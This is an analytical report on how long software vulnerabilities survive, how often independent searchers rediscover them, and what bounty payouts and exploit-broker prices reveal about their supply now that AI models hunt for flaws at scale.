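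Developers usually record when they fixed a flaw, but not when they introduced it. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore estimated when each flaw was introduced by checking the project's history for when the lines around the fix had last been changed, then taking a weighted average of those dates. The estimates are poor for any single flaw, with a standard deviation in the errors of more than 900 days, but the errors largely cancel out over many flaws. The method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days for 1,171 flaws whose origins people had traced by hand.

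Across the whole sample, the average code lifetime was about four years, but projects differed widely:

| Project | Average code lifetime (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Tcpdump (network analyser) | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All flaws in the 11 projects | 4.1 | 3.0 |

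Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as in RAND's model. Most flaws went fairly quickly and a minority lasted for more than a decade.

GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, also estimated in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that flaws survive about four years. This estimate is probably too high, because GitHub counted every version that security notices listed as affected. Those notices often list all versions before the fix, even if the flaw appeared only recently.

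A flaw is useful to an attacker for only part of its time in the code. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, measures a flaw's lifetime from the release of the first affected version to the release of the patch. Many mistakes never reach a release. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) looked at 53 kernel releases and found that developers made most of their pre-release fixes in the first few days of work on a release.

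Ordinary kernel bugs also seem to get fixed sooner than security flaws. Jenny Guanni Qu of the investment firm Pebblebed measured how long bugs lasted using a label that kernel developers attach to a fix to identify the change that caused the problem. Across about 125,000 fixes, the average bug had survived for 2.1 years, less than half the average for kernel security flaws in the table. The median was 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*, and the oldest had lasted 20.7 years. One likely reason is that ordinary bugs annoy users, who report them, while a security flaw may cause no trouble until someone exploits it.

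The evidence is less clear on whether some kinds of mistake last longer than others. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) reports that race conditions, which appear only when operations happen in an unlucky order, survive more than twice as long as other kernel bugs. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that kernel flaws of this general kind had the longest average lifetime, at 5.2 years, but the differences between types were small enough to be due to chance.

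In that study, the average age of the flaws fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days annually. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought developers were probably adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. A more optimistic explanation is that developers were clearing an old backlog faster than they were adding to it, as a kernel developer had suggested to the journalist Jonathan Corbet in 2010. The researchers thought this less likely because a shrinking backlog should have changed the shape of the distribution of ages, which stayed exponential.

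They did find that flaws were younger on average than the code around them, and that the gap was widening in Chromium. This is a hopeful sign, since some of the oldest code may have few flaws left that anyone can find. Researchers have looked for the same effect in the OpenBSD operating system.

### Only found flaws have ages

These studies measure code lifetimes only for flaws that somebody has found. The flaws still hidden include the ones that will turn out to have lasted longest.

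Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a program. Half are easy to find and are found after two years, while the other half take thirty. When the program is ten years old, every flaw found so far has lasted two years, although the true average is sixteen. The code then contains 600 flaws, made up of 100 easy ones that nobody has found yet and all 500 of the hard ones. Multiplying 100 flaws a year by the measured two years gives an estimate of only 200.

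This bias may explain part of the ranking in the table, since Chromium is much younger than OpenSSL or Tcpdump and has had less time to produce a very old flaw. It also affects comparisons over time. Qu found that the share of kernel bugs discovered within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. But a study done in January 2026 could not include any 2022 bugs that take five years to find.

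Suppose, for example, that developers find a tenth of each year's bugs in each of the next ten years. Once all the 2010 bugs have been found, the share found in the first year is 10%. After three years, only three-tenths of the 2022 bugs have been found, a third of them in the first year. The share has risen from 10% to 33% although nobody is finding bugs any faster. The figure of exactly 0% for 2010 is also suspicious, and probably means that developers seldom recorded the origins of bugs at that time. Some of the improvement may still be real, but these percentages can't show how much.

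This problem affects RAND's study less. Ablon and Bogart had access to flaws the public had not found, so their survival analysis could include them. It still covered only flaws that BUSBY had found.

### Lifetimes since AI joined the search

RAND's data end in 2016, and Alexopoulos and colleagues' data end in 2020. The lifetimes they measured therefore reflect how fast people found flaws by hand and with the automated tools of the time. The median of 22 days to write an exploit is also dated, because Mythos Preview has since written one overnight.

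If AI speeds up public discovery, flaws in secret collections should be exposed sooner. At ten times RAND's yearly rate of exposure, half of a collection would be public in about 14 months instead of 12 years. This assumes AI speeds up the discovery of every flaw equally, including the kind that secret groups look for, and nobody has shown that it does.

The average age of newly found flaws should rise at first. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected this with fuzzing, which came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. They thought the new tool would raise the average age for a while by finding very old flaws, then lower it by catching new ones early. They saw neither effect in the Linux kernel, where old flaws kept appearing as long as the tools kept improving. Fuzzers found a batch of flaws in the code for USB devices in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different fuzzing technique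 later found more in code that people already regarded as well tested.

Curl's 2026 releases look like the early part of that pattern. The June release fixed 18 flaws, a record for curl at the time. The security company AISLE attributes 11 of them to AI-driven companies or researchers using AI models, according to Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. AISLE's system found six, including the one from 2001. The next release fixed nine more, and daniel.haxx.se's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another 22 for October. Those three releases account for about a fifth of all security flaws curl has ever fixed.

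These counts show a burst of discovery in one program but do not provide a new estimate of how long flaws survive. A rise in the average age of curl's reported flaws would not provide one either, since it could mean that AI is clearing out old flaws or that the code holds more of them than anyone thought.

How long a flaw lasts before it is repaired also depends increasingly on how fast maintainers can work. Curl's maintainers were so worn down by reports that they accepted none in July 2026. Any flaw that someone tried to report that month stayed in the code until at least August, however quickly an AI had found it.

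## How often two searchers find the same flaw

A burst of fixes like curl's hurts attackers only if it covers flaws that they have found or would have found later. If attackers hold A flaws, and defenders independently find and fix a share r of them, the attackers are left with

A × (1 − r).

Of 100 secret flaws, 95 remain if r is 5%, which is close to RAND's yearly figure of 5.7%. If r is 13%, close to the best-known estimate from bug trackers, 87 remain. If r is 33%, close to one software project's experience in 2026, 67 remain.

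Even the highest of these rates leaves attackers with plenty of flaws to use, because one flaw may be enough to break into a system. Suppose an attacker knows ten flaws in one product, and defenders have a 33% chance of finding each. The defenders' chance of finding all ten is about 1 in 65,000 (0.33^10). If they had a 95% chance of finding each flaw, their chance of finding all ten would be about 60%.

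The rate also depends on which list the overlap is divided by. If attackers hold 100 flaws, defenders have found 1,000, and 33 are on both lists, the overlap is 33% of the attackers' list but only 3.3% of the defenders'. The formula uses the share of the attackers' list, here 33%. Because attackers don't publish their lists, most studies instead measure how often two people report the same flaw to its maker.

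### Bug trackers before AI

Of the 182 flaws that Microsoft's security bulletins credited to a named finder between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. Ozment reported this count in 2005 in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, after using public reports and emails to check whether people credited with the same flaw had worked separately. He thought it was an underestimate, since Microsoft may not have credited every later finder. The paper tested Rescorla's argument that rediscovery was rare enough to ignore, in which case publishing flaws mostly helps attackers.

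The best-known estimate comes from *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), who had to correct it within months. Their first version covered more than 4,300 flaws and found that 15% to 20% were discovered at least twice within a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. That version also suggested that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered.

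Commenters soon found problems, and in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) conceded two errors. Many of the Chrome "duplicates" came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The claim about flaws that governments keep secret was only a thought experiment, because nobody outside an intelligence agency knows what kinds it keeps.

For the revised version, the researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, at least two parties reported 340 (12.7%). The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that represents only two of 57 flaws, and the records are incomplete. For example, OpenSSL credited only Google's Neel Mehta with finding the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, although he and the Finnish company Codenomicon found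 it within days of each other.

Less serious flaws may be easier to find twice. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its rediscovery rate was 16.9% for flaws in its most severe category and 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) used far more data: 25,358 reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. In stable releases, the versions ordinary people use, a second person also found 8.6% of the Chromium flaws and 9.3% of the Firefox flaws. Second reports were most common in the first few days after the first report, then continued at a lower rate. The researchers concluded that a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

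### Why the rates don't compare directly

| Study | Flaws | When a second find could count | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft, 2002–2004 | Before the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Four products, 2009–2017 | Before the flaw became public | 12.7% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable releases | While people still reported it (average time to patch: 81 days) | 8.6% |
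| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable releases | While people still reported it (average time to patch: 74 days) | 9.3% |

Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so a software maker that patches slowly records more duplicate reports than one that patches quickly. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone else finds a given flaw. A maker that patches in 12 days will record a rediscovery rate of 0.8%, one that takes 80 days will record 5%, and one that takes a year will record 22%.

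The first two delays are close to Chromium's actual averages for development and stable releases. The rediscovery rate was 4.3% for flaws that affected only development releases, half the rate for flaws in stable releases. But flaws in stable releases stayed open more than six times as long, and 1,297 outside reporters found flaws in them, compared with 198 for development releases. Atefi and colleagues therefore concluded that the development flaws were easier to find, despite their lower rediscovery rate.

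The measured rate of rediscovery also depends on whether one counts duplicate reports or rediscovered flaws. The Chromium data contain 18 duplicate reports for every 100 original ones, but if five people report the same flaw, that counts as four duplicates and only one rediscovered flaw.

The studies also compare different populations. RAND compared a secret collection with public disclosures, which is close to what the formula requires. The browser studies compare people who report flaws with one another, and those people read each other's work. Herr and colleagues give the example of two well-known researchers who found a string of flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone watching would have known where to look next.

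One small sample comes from a real government arsenal. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency, and someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws those tools exploited. That is 20%, but a sample of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Willy Tarreau, a software developer, said in a comment quoted in April 2026 that reports to the Linux kernel's private security list had risen in about two years from two or three a week to five to ten a day, most of them correct (Willison, 2026). He was also seeing two people report the same bug every day, which "never happened before." In May, the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers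 in junk security reports*.

Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, asked whether flaws found by a large language model (LLM) were still worth keeping secret, and other maintainers described their experience of duplicate reports on a public mailing list. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat replied that separate groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws during embargoes. Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) added that duplicate reports of kernel flaws arrived within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people reported "maybe a third of valid security bugs" more than once.

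Bagnall also noticed that each invalid report was wrong in a different way. The security company Snyk reports a similar pattern in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), an experiment in which AI models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the flaws they found that were on Snyk's reference list, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of their other findings. Some of those other findings may be real, but the pattern suggests that a duplicate report is mild evidence that the flaw is real.

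A poster from a firm called ROI AI wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that they had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project without hearing of any duplicates. If a third of that project's flaws had duplicates, the chance of finding none among twelve would be under 1%. If a tenth did, the chance would be 28%. So either the rate varies a lot between projects or this project's maintainers don't tell people about duplicates.

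Samba's figure of one third is also less of a break with the past than it seems, since Bugcrowd's 28.1% dates from 2017. The kernel's change is more striking, but it doesn't prove that any two searchers have become more likely to find the same flaw, because more reports alone would produce more duplicates. Suppose any two reports in the same week have a 1 in 200 chance of describing the same flaw. With two or three reports a week, there are about three pairs to compare, and a duplicate appears roughly once in fifteen months. With about 50 reports a week, there are well over a thousand pairs, and a duplicate appears about once a day.

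The cause matters little to an attacker who is keeping a flaw secret. The more searchers there are, the more likely one of them is to find it, provided they look in the same places.

### Secrets and embargoes

An embargo can't hide a flaw from people who find it on their own. Even before AI, this made long embargoes unreliable for some products. Herr and colleagues found that for 20% of Android flaws, someone else reported the same flaw within three months of the first report.

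Stanley, who was dealing with a flood of AI-assisted reports, was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that an LLM had found, and to stop embargoing such flaws. He also worried that a maintainer who asks a chatbot for help with a secret flaw might make it easier for the next user to find, because companies that run LLM services may train on what users type.

The Linux kernel's developers have since adopted a version of his first idea. In *Security bugs*, their instructions for reporters, they tell anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day", but to withhold the code that triggers it. For flaws that are not yet public, the kernel team will delay a finished fix by at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. According to Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle, the makers of three widely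 used programs for looking up internet addresses seem to agree with Stanley.

Bagnall's reason for keeping some coordination is that LLMs also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it matters more that all distributors release the patch at the same time. The two arguments are compatible if embargoes become very short. An embargo of a few days gives distributors time to prepare and leaves other searchers less time to find the flaw than one of several months.

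Governments that hoard flaws also risk someone else finding them. When the first version of his study came out, Trey Herr told CyberScoop that governments should keep fewer flaws or scrutinise each one harder if rediscovery is common. A criminal group has no duty to the public, but common rediscovery would give it a reason to use its exploits sooner.

### Sparse and dense sampling

Chauvin describes the change as a move from sparse to dense sampling. In sparse sampling, attackers and defenders each search a small part of a huge amount of software. If they choose where to look independently, they seldom find the same flaws, so attackers keep most of theirs. In dense sampling, defenders search nearly everything and find nearly all of the flaws, including most of those that attackers hold.

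If both sides search at random, r equals the share of all flaws that defenders have found. The recapture method uses the same logic. Once defenders have found 90% of all flaws, attackers keep a tenth of the flaws they had found.

Chauvin thinks fuzzing never achieved this because it takes a lot of work to set up for each program and cannot detect many kinds of flaw. AI can read almost any code with little preparation. He guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. His main reason is that nobody had seriously searched most of that code before, and severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right lines. He makes exceptions for race conditions, some memory errors and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

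If the guess is right, attackers would keep only 20 to 30 of every 100 severe flaws they held in that code. But an attacker with ten flaws in one product would still have about a 94% chance of keeping at least one if defenders had a 75% chance of finding each. Defenders would need about a 99% chance of finding each flaw to have a 90% chance of removing all ten.

### Shared tools, shared blind spots

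Many of the duplicate findings in 2026 come from people running the same tools, which makes them weaker evidence that searchers have found a large share of the flaws. Two people who ask the same model to read the same file may both find one flaw and miss the same five others. Ozment listed similar tools first among his reasons for rediscovery, two decades before LLMs could do this work.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured how often different models find the same flaws. It tested ten small, cheap models on 95 flaws that AISLE's system had already found in eight projects. Each model made four attempts, and the researchers told it which files to examine. The best model found 65 of the 95. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none.

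These two numbers are far higher than chance would produce. If the models' successes were independent, their individual success rates would imply only about a 3% chance that at least one flaw escaped all ten. Mostly, the same flaws are easy or hard for all the models. Running several models therefore adds little over rerunning the best one. One attempt by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model.

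Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C, the language used for OpenSSL, curl and much other infrastructure software. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C. Both rates are probably higher than they would be in real searches, where nobody tells the model which file contains the flaw. The test also could not include flaws that AISLE's own system had missed.

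More capable models also miss some of the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on code changes that each introduced a vulnerability. The best four each caught about three in four vulnerabilities, and the top three together caught about nine in ten. All eight missed the same 23, far more than independent errors would produce.

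Chauvin thinks this helps defenders. If both sides review the same code with the same model, a defender will find most of what the attacker finds, and the flaws that both miss do no immediate harm. This advantage disappears if the attacker searches different code or has a better model.

### Different code and better models

Chauvin notes that some attackers deliberately look for flaws in code that public fuzzing projects don't cover. If attackers do half their searching in code that no defender examines, defenders who find 90% of the flaws everywhere else remove only 45% of the attackers' stock of flaws.

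The browser data offer weak evidence of such a mismatch. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. In Firefox, outside bug hunters rarely reported flaws in the component where attackers had exploited the most. With so few cases, this could be chance, and attackers may also choose flaws for their usefulness rather than because nobody else is looking. AI makes it easier for defenders to search neglected code, but someone still has to decide to search it and then fix any flaws found.

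A private model may find flaws that public models miss in the same files. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three other models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, and each model had three tries at each flaw. Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw, five of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Together, the models found three of the six flaws, including one that GPT-5.5 came across while looking for another.

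The sample is tiny, and the budgets were much smaller than those of a full search. The model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 also appears in the methods under an older model's technical name, so its single success may be weak evidence about newer Claude models. The result is still roughly in line with HoF-Bench, where even the best model found only 62% of the flaws in C.

Defenders had the lead with Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it to selected organisations before any model of its class was generally available. An attacker with a private model would have the lead instead. The code-review study gives some idea of how much such a lead matters, because it tested two generations of one OpenAI model with the same settings. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. A defender with the older model would therefore leave 58 flaws for an attacker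 with the newer one, but only four if they swapped models.

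## What bug bounties and exploit prices say about supply

Exploit brokers pay far more than bug-bounty programmes, but they want working exploits, which they resell in secret to governments and other clients. Either price might show whether flaws are running out. As flaws in a piece of software become scarcer, each new one should take longer to find, and buyers should have to pay more for it.

Suppose a bug hunter whose time is worth $100 an hour needs 20 hours to find a flaw. The search costs $2,000, so hunters who work for money will stop if the reward stays below that. If nine-tenths of the flaws disappear, a search takes roughly 200 hours, and the reward has to rise to about $20,000. A tenfold rise in price would therefore suggest that 90% of the findable flaws had gone, but only if nothing else had affected the price.

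### What else moves prices

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price and is worth the payoff a buyer expects from using it. Security researcher Charlie Miller gave an early example in 2007, when he published an account of selling a Linux zero-day. One US government agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then settled on $50,000 without that condition. Another agency offered $10,000. These figures appear in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation that AI research agents helped to produce.

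A sudden rise in demand can also push up exploit prices without a matching drop in the supply of flaws. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, citing "high demand on the market", SecurityWeek reported.

Better built-in protections also raise prices, because an attacker may need a chain, an exploit that combines several flaws, to get past them. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered more for Android chains than for iPhone chains for the first time, at up to $2.5 million against $2 million. Security Affairs quotes the company as saying that full chains had become very hard and slow to develop because Android's security had improved so much. If a new protection means an attack needs five flaws instead of one, the price of an attack might rise fivefold even though each flaw is as common as before.

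Brokers also pay for secrecy and reliability. A bounty hunter can often earn a reward by showing that a flaw exists, whereas a broker's client wants an exploit that works every time on an unsuspecting target. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares broker offers with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the company's bounty programme, which reports the flaws to the products' makers so they can fix them. For phones, brokers offer roughly 20 to 40 times as much. Some of that gap probably exists because the exploits brokers want are harder to build, since the highest offers are for "zero-click" exploits, which work without the victim doing anything.

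### Why each hunter's finds dry up

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome's programme paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, or roughly $1,160 each, and Firefox's paid about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $3,000 each. Firefox paid a fixed amount per flaw, while Chrome paid little for most flaws and a lot for a few, so the higher average does not necessarily mean that Firefox's flaws were harder to find.

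The rewards are also a poor guide to the cost of a search. Among hunters who were paid, the most common number of rewards was one, and the typical income was far below a salary. Many hunters presumably work for interest or reputation, so a vendor can buy flaws for less than the time spent finding them is worth.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Most programmes received a burst of valid reports soon after launch, followed by a slow decline. After t weeks, the rate of rewarded finds was roughly proportional to

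1 / t^0.4.

By this formula, the rate falls to about 40% of its first-week level by the tenth week and to about 16% by the hundredth.

That looks like a program running out of flaws, but individual hunters were running out of finds much faster. Within one programme, a hunter's chance of reaching a kth find fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward for getting that far grew as k^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it changed as

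k^−1.85 × k^1.40 = k^−0.45.

Within a single programme, a hunter was about one-seventieth as likely to make a tenth find as a first. The total reward was 25 times larger by the tenth find, but the expected payoff had fallen to about 35% of its starting level. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slightly with the number of finds, k, as k^0.19, so it made sense for hunters to move on to other programmes. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month when a new one opened.

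Maillart and colleagues think that each hunter finds the flaws that suit their skills and then gets stuck, while a newcomer can still find others. This fits the low rediscovery rates that Atefi and colleagues measured in Chromium and Firefox. It also fits the result that programmes with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many finds, though part of that difference may arise because programmes with a lot of easy flaws attract more hunters.

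MacSurfer's *With Millions Paid in Hacker Bug Bounties, Is the Internet Any Safer?* quotes Chris Evans, who then led Chromium's reward programme, on a "fairly sustained drop-off" in bug reports, which Google took as a sign that bounties had improved security. Google's own fuzzing team was also finding fewer bugs, which the departure of bounty hunters can't explain. Chromium may well have been running short of the flaws that those hunters and fuzzers could find. But AI models found a critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in 2026.

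### Current rewards and broker offers

Google paid about $17 million in bounties across all its products in 2025, according to ForkLog. Its record single payment, in 2022, was $605,000 for a chain of five Android flaws, or $121,000 per flaw. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, with bonuses that can more than double it again, according to an announcement quoted in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025). Ordinary serious flaws earn much less. For example, Apple paid $150,000 for a flaw in the servers that handle some of its AI requests, as reported in August 2026 in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026).

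Broker offers go higher. TrendAI collected these offers by Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, in early 2026:

| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, zero-click chain | $5 million |
| Safari on a phone, one-click chain | $2.5–3.5 million |
| Chrome on a phone, one-click chain | $2–3 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million |
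| Firefox on a desktop computer, full chain | $300,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment, running code remotely | $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear router, running code remotely | $50,000 |

Crowdfense also offers up to $9 million for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message. Its highest offer in 2019 was $3 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

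The fivefold gap between Chrome and Firefox exploit prices could mean that Firefox is easier to break into, or that fewer valuable targets use it. The low price of exploits for network equipment is more informative. TrendAI considers these exploits underpriced because a single one can get a spy agency into hundreds of organisations. If demand is that strong and the price is still only $100,000, such exploits are probably easy to obtain.

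These are all advertised maximums, and actual sale prices can be far lower. In one case from the compilation of historical prices, a former manager at a US defence contractor stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million in total, about $160,000 each. During part of that period, Operation Zero was advertising up to $20 million for some phone chains. The eight exploits may have been for less valuable targets, and a thief is in a poor position to bargain, so the case doesn't show how far below their advertised maximums brokers usually pay.

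### The bounty closures of 2025 and 2026

Several bug bounty programmes have stopped paying because of AI, after being swamped with reports that were mostly wrong. Invalid reports are not evidence of how many flaws exist, so the halted payments don't show that flaws have become too common to be worth buying.

Curl ended its paid rewards after spending more than $90,000 on 81 confirmed flaws, or a little over $1,100 each. Its record batches of real fixes in 2026 came after the payments had stopped, so curl still had flaws to find, and people still reported them without a reward.

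Google's open-source reward programme stopped accepting reports of product flaws on 1 October 2026. The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Google complained in March about two kinds of invalid reports, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026). Some included invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and others identified real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach or that hardly mattered. Google responded by demanding stronger proof for some reports and dropping rewards for some flaws in its less important projects.

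The number of valid reports can rise even as their share of all reports falls. If a programme used to get 100 reports a month, 30 of them valid, and now gets 1,000, 50 of them valid, the valid share has dropped from 30% to 5%. The programme now gets two-thirds more valid reports, but its staff have to read ten times as many reports to find them. Google has not published the counts that would show whether this happened in its programme.

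The number of valid finds appears to have risen as well. Google's AI agent PageBreak has found more than 500 flaws of one type in the company's web applications. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, says Google is "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI models have found, both inside and outside the company.

The pause at HackerOne also seems to have involved real flaws. Shostack's *Vulnerability Finding* cites an April 2026 report in the trade publication Dark Reading that HackerOne had paused bounties because of an "AI-Led Remediation Crisis". "Remediation" means repair, so there were apparently too few people to fix flaws, as well as too few to reject bad reports. By Shostack's count, seven of the top ten teams on HackerOne were AI systems, and they could hardly have ranked that high with invalid reports.

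### What an AI-found flaw costs

Published figures for the cost of finding a flaw with AI run from about $4 to about $10,000, and they measure different things.

The best-documented figures come from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, as summarised in the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026). One run that found a critical networking flaw cost under $50, but that figure leaves out the failed runs, and nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. A search of FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 over several hundred runs and found the 16-year-old flaw that automated tests had missed. This figure is more useful because it includes the failed runs. Finding a flaw in a typical program would cost less, because few programs have been tested as much as FFmpeg. If the FFmpeg search also found other real flaws, the cost per flaw was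 lower.

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracks the cost of finding one critical flaw in V8 with AI models that anyone can buy. An earlier model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint, which sells AI security testing, already knew the flaw was there. Someone searching unfamiliar code would also pay for searches that find nothing and for checking false alarms, so the test is better evidence of how fast the cost is falling than of what it costs to find a new flaw.

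The best available estimate of the cost of finding a new, confirmed flaw with AI is probably $10,000 for heavily tested software and much less for neglected code. These figures exclude the time people spend checking and repairing what the AI finds. Turning a flaw into a usable exploit costs extra. For under $2,000, Mythos Preview turned one known Linux flaw into an exploit that gave full control of a machine.

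### Whether strong exploits got cheaper

Advertised prices for the strongest exploits have not visibly fallen. Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* puts the top of the market at $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7–9 million now. Vlcek, whose company AISLE sells AI tools for finding flaws, concludes that AI has made only shallow flaws easy to find. On this view, brokers will pay almost nothing for a flaw that everyone can find with public models, while flaws that only one searcher can find keep their value.

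The argument is plausible, but the prices are too old to test it. Crowdfense's $9 million offer dates from 2024, and TrendAI surveyed the broker's list just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. These prices don't reflect how AI searches since then have affected the market.

Even a fall in prices would be hard to interpret, because AI also shortens how long an exploit stays useful. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) coins the term "half-day" for an exploit of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet, but that someone will probably find soon because AI models search the software heavily. d'Antoine, who runs an offensive security research firm, expects the market for half-days to swing quickly between glut and shortage.

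Suppose a spy agency would pay $1 million for each year of secret access to a certain phone. An exploit that lasts five years is worth $5 million to the agency, and one that lasts six months is worth $500,000. A shorter lifespan could therefore cut the price by 90% even if exploits remained just as hard to build. But the agency would then need ten exploits to cover five years, and that extra demand would push the price back up.

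### Bounties as a measure of abundance

Bounty records can establish a minimum number of exploitable flaws, because each confirmed report is a real flaw that someone could have exploited. With care, they also allow comparisons, such as between phones and routers. They can't show how many flaws remain, because the hunters, their tools and the payment rules keep changing.

The cost of finding the next flaw would be a better guide to supply if the program and the searcher stayed the same. Suppose someone spends $10,000 running one AI model on one version of a program and finds 20 real flaws, at $500 each. After the maker fixes them, a second $10,000 search with the same model finds five more, at $2,000 each. Changes in demand, secrecy or reward rules could not explain that rise, so the program would be running short of flaws this model can find.

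## Whether repeated searching empties a code base

The best evidence that searching depletes a code base would be the same searcher finding fewer flaws over time with the same effort on the same code, but such evidence is rare. Most studies count only how many flaws people report each year. That count can fall because researchers have moved on to a newer program. It can also rise while the number of remaining flaws shrinks, because more people are searching or their tools have improved.

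### The founding dispute

In 2004, Rescorla looked for depletion and found little sign of it. He reasoned that if fixing flaws thins them out, each release of a program should yield fewer as it ages. His data came from ICAT, a US government index of known flaws, as it stood in May 2003. He counted the flaws reported in each quarter after the launch of four releases: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a statistically significant decline. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, and only one of the four years he examined, 1999, showed a clear decline.

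Rescorla then pooled 1,391 flaws of all ages. He knew this would exaggerate depletion, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have produced a ten-year-old flaw. In the curve he fitted to the pooled data, the number of flaws found falls with age as

e^(−t/48.6),

where t is in months. Half of the flaws would come to light within 48.6 × ln 2 ≈ 34 months, or 2.8 years. (The paper's text gives 2.5 years in one place and about three and a half in another.) Even this favourable reading implied slow depletion, and Rescorla could not rule out that there was none.

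But his data were too limited to rule out depletion. The trend lines for three of the four releases sloped downwards, and FreeBSD produced only about three flaws a quarter, which makes a decline hard to tell from chance. His only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also what he was trying to explain.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), addressed the question with better data on one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one by hand to the version that introduced it. The first version they studied already contained 87 of them. They followed only those 87, because flaws in newer code could have hidden an improvement in the old code.

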